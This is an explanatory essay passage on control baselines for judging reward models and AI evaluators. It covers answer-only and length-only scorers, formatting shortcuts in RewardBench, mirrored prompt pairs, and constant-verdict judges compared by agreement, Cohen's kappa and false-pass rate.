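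An answer-only scorer may not need the problem very often, because a written solution tends to repeat the problem's numbers and what it asks for. A reader can then reconstruct most of the problem and check the working. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses this link between answer and prompt by training a decoder to recover the prompt from the answer. Hiding the problem from the scorer is therefore a less severe defect than it looks. It should matter most for solutions that are internally correct but answer a different question, and a benchmark with few of those will make an answer-only scorer look good.

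The prompt matters much more for comparing answers to different prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with one generic instruction, a prompt's average model score barely tracked its average human rating. The correlation fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15.

Deleting the prompt from a trained reward model's input also creates a kind of input that was absent from its training data, so the model may do worse than a scorer designed to work without prompts. A fairer control would be a copy of the reward model trained on the same pairs without the prompts. It is unclear whether anyone has ranked such a copy on RewardBench or its successors.

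### Length and style

Length-only controls are easier to build, and one has appeared in a public ranking of AI judges for years. *AlpacaEval* uses a language model to compare chatbots' answers. Its developers tested candidate judges, including a rule that always prefers the longer answer, against human preferences for about 650 pairs of answers. The last column shows the correlation between each judge's ranking of nine chatbots and the human ranking.

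| Judge | Agreement with human majority | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best version of GPT-4 | 69.2% | 0.97 |
| A single human | 65.7% | 1.00 |
| **Longer answer** | 62.2% | 0.27 |
| ChatGPT | 57.3% | 0.72 |

The length rule agreed with the majority more often than ChatGPT did, and nearly as often as a single human annotator. The developers suggest that the bias may come from the annotators, who chose the longer answer 64% of the time when the lengths clearly differed. Longer answers may also have been more complete, which would make some of the preference reasonable.

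The rule did far worse at ranking whole chatbots, although nine chatbots are too few for a reliable correlation. Agreement on individual pairs therefore made the rule look much more useful than it would be for AlpacaEval's main purpose. The developers recommend avoiding judges that choose the longer answer more than about 70% of the time. They later adjusted AlpacaEval's results for length, which raised the results' correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

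Nobody seems to have published a length-only score for RewardBench or its main successors. Computing one would take a few lines of code, and there is reason to expect a result other than 50%. In the preference data that *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) used for testing, the preferred answer was the longer one in 58% of pairs, so always choosing the longer answer would score 58%.

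RewardBench also contains formatting clues to the correct answers. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), correct answers to the benchmark's maths problems appear in a LaTeX box, while wrong ones follow the heading "# Answer". A rule that looks for the box could get these pairs right without doing any maths. The best reward models score above 95% on RewardBench, and a style-only control would help show how much of that score requires judgment.

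*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) provides indirect evidence. It found that reward models trained on answers cut to 40% or 50% of their length did about as well on RewardBench as models trained on the full answers. The opening of an answer may usually reveal its quality, or tone and format may be enough to identify the better answer in many of the benchmark's pairs. Scoring only the openings of RewardBench's own answers, with and without their formatting, would help distinguish these explanations.

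Newer benchmarks try to remove such clues. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) says RM-Bench tests whether reward models can detect subtle differences and resist the influence of style. It also reports that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. But harder questions don't necessarily contain fewer shortcuts, and a flawed control could check whether these do.

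Another possible shortcut is to judge an answer by which model wrote it. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly prefer text from the language model they were built on. A control that scored answers only by which model wrote them would show whether a benchmark rewards this preference. The paper recommends including answers from many models, which should at least stop the preference from consistently helping one group of reward models.

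### Mirrored pairs

Another solution is to use every pair of answers twice, with prompts that call for opposite preferences. Of the two answers about inflation, for example, the explanation is better for the lesson and the definition for the glossary.

| Prompt | Better answer | Choice by length | Choice by the reward model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson for ten-year-olds | Explanation | Explanation | Explanation (by 3 points) |
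| Glossary entry | Definition | Explanation | Explanation (by 1 point) |

This works like matching two images with two captions. A scorer that uses only the answers makes the same choice both times and is right exactly once, so it always gets 50% if ties count as half.

*RMGAP* (2026) extends the idea to four answers in different styles and has a language model write a prompt to suit each one. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one goes with a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers. If a scorer that sees only the answers has to choose the best of the four, it picks the same one every time and is right for one prompt in four. If it instead compares each prompt's intended answer with the other three one at a time, every pair of answers comes up twice with opposite preferences, so it scores 50%.

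Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averages about 70% on *RMGAP*, so it must be using the prompts. A score near 50% on mirrored pairs would be harder to interpret. The scores from the reward model in the table change with the prompt, but the explanation scores higher under both prompts, so the model gets 50%, the same as the length rule.

Mirrored pairs don't remove shortcuts that depend on both the prompt and the answer. The language model that wrote the *RMGAP* prompts was given the answers, so it may have reused some of their words. A reward model could then pick the right answer by matching its words to those in the prompt. A control that counted the words shared by the prompt and each answer would test for this, but a control that used only the answer could not.

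Pairs in which a change of prompt reverses the preferred answer can't test every kind of quality. An explanation that gets inflation backwards is worse than a correct one whether the prompt asks for an explanation for children or a glossary entry, and no natural prompt would reverse that preference. Benchmarks still need ordinary pairs to test for factual errors, and those pairs still need an answer-only control.

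### A judge that always says "pass"

AI judges often give a verdict on a single piece of work, such as whether an agent succeeded, instead of comparing two. For these judges, the simplest control is one that always gives the same verdict. Suppose 80 of 100 agent runs succeeded. A judge that always says "pass" agrees with the true outcomes 80% of the time. Another judge accepts 85% of the successes and rejects half the failures. It is right about 68 successes and 10 failures, or 78% of the runs, so a ranking by agreement places it below the judge that always says "pass".

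Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two sets of verdicts would reach by chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The second judge passes 78 runs, 68 of them successes and 10 failures. If its verdicts were unrelated to the outcomes, it would agree on a pass 0.78 × 0.80 of the time and on a fail 0.22 × 0.20 of the time, for a total chance agreement of 0.668. Its kappa is (0.78 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668), or 0.34. The constant judge's chance agreement is 0.80, the same as its actual agreement, so its kappa is 0.

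| Judge | Successes passed | Failures passed | Agreement | Kappa | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "pass" | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 0 | 100% |
| Second judge | 68 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 78% | 0.34 | 50% |
| Always "fail" | 0 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 20% | 0 | 0% |

Kappa depends on how many runs succeeded as well as on the judge, so comparing kappas from different benchmarks is risky. If only 20 of the 100 runs had succeeded and the second judge had kept the same error rates, its kappa would be 0.21. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists accuracy, correlation and kappa among the usual ways to check AI judges against people. Only some of these expose a judge that gives every run the same verdict.

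The last column of the table is the share of failed runs that the judge passes. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, argue that this number matters more than overall agreement. A false pass can put a broken agent into use, whereas a false fail only requires another attempt.

The RubricForge paper tested judges on 62 runs from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, only 10 of which had succeeded. RubricForge rewrites a judge's grading instructions after comparing its verdicts with known outcomes. The paper compared it with G-Eval, which uses general hand-written instructions, and with constant judges, which give every run the same verdict. Constant baselines are standard for classifiers when most examples belong to one class.

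| Judge | Successes passed | Failures passed | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always "fail"** | 0 of 10 | 0 of 52 | 83.9% | 0 |
| RubricForge | 2 of 10 | 6 of 52 | 77.4% | 0.09 |
| G-Eval | 2 of 10 | 9 of 52 | 72.6% | 0.03 |
| **Passes every run** | 10 of 10 | 52 of 52 | 16.1% | 0 |

The judge that fails every run has the highest agreement, which supports the argument against ranking by agreement. But it also has a false-pass rate of zero, so ranking by false passes alone would put it first. The false-pass rate is informative only alongside the share of successful runs that a judge accepts.

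By that standard, neither real judge did well, since each missed eight of the ten successes. RubricForge passed six failed runs and G-Eval passed nine, a reduction of a third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as about half. The two judges disagreed on only three runs, which account for the whole difference in both agreement and false passes. Quinn and colleagues report that the difference in agreement is not statistically significant (p = 0.248), and the same three runs can't provide stronger evidence of a difference in false passes.

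A simple combined measure is the share of successes accepted minus the false-pass rate. Both constant judges score exactly 0, and a judge that tosses a coin scores 0 on average. The second judge in the invented example scores 0.35 (0.85 − 0.50) regardless of how many runs succeeded. RubricForge scores 0.08 and G-Eval 0.03, but the test has only ten successes, so one more correct pass would add 0.10 to either score.
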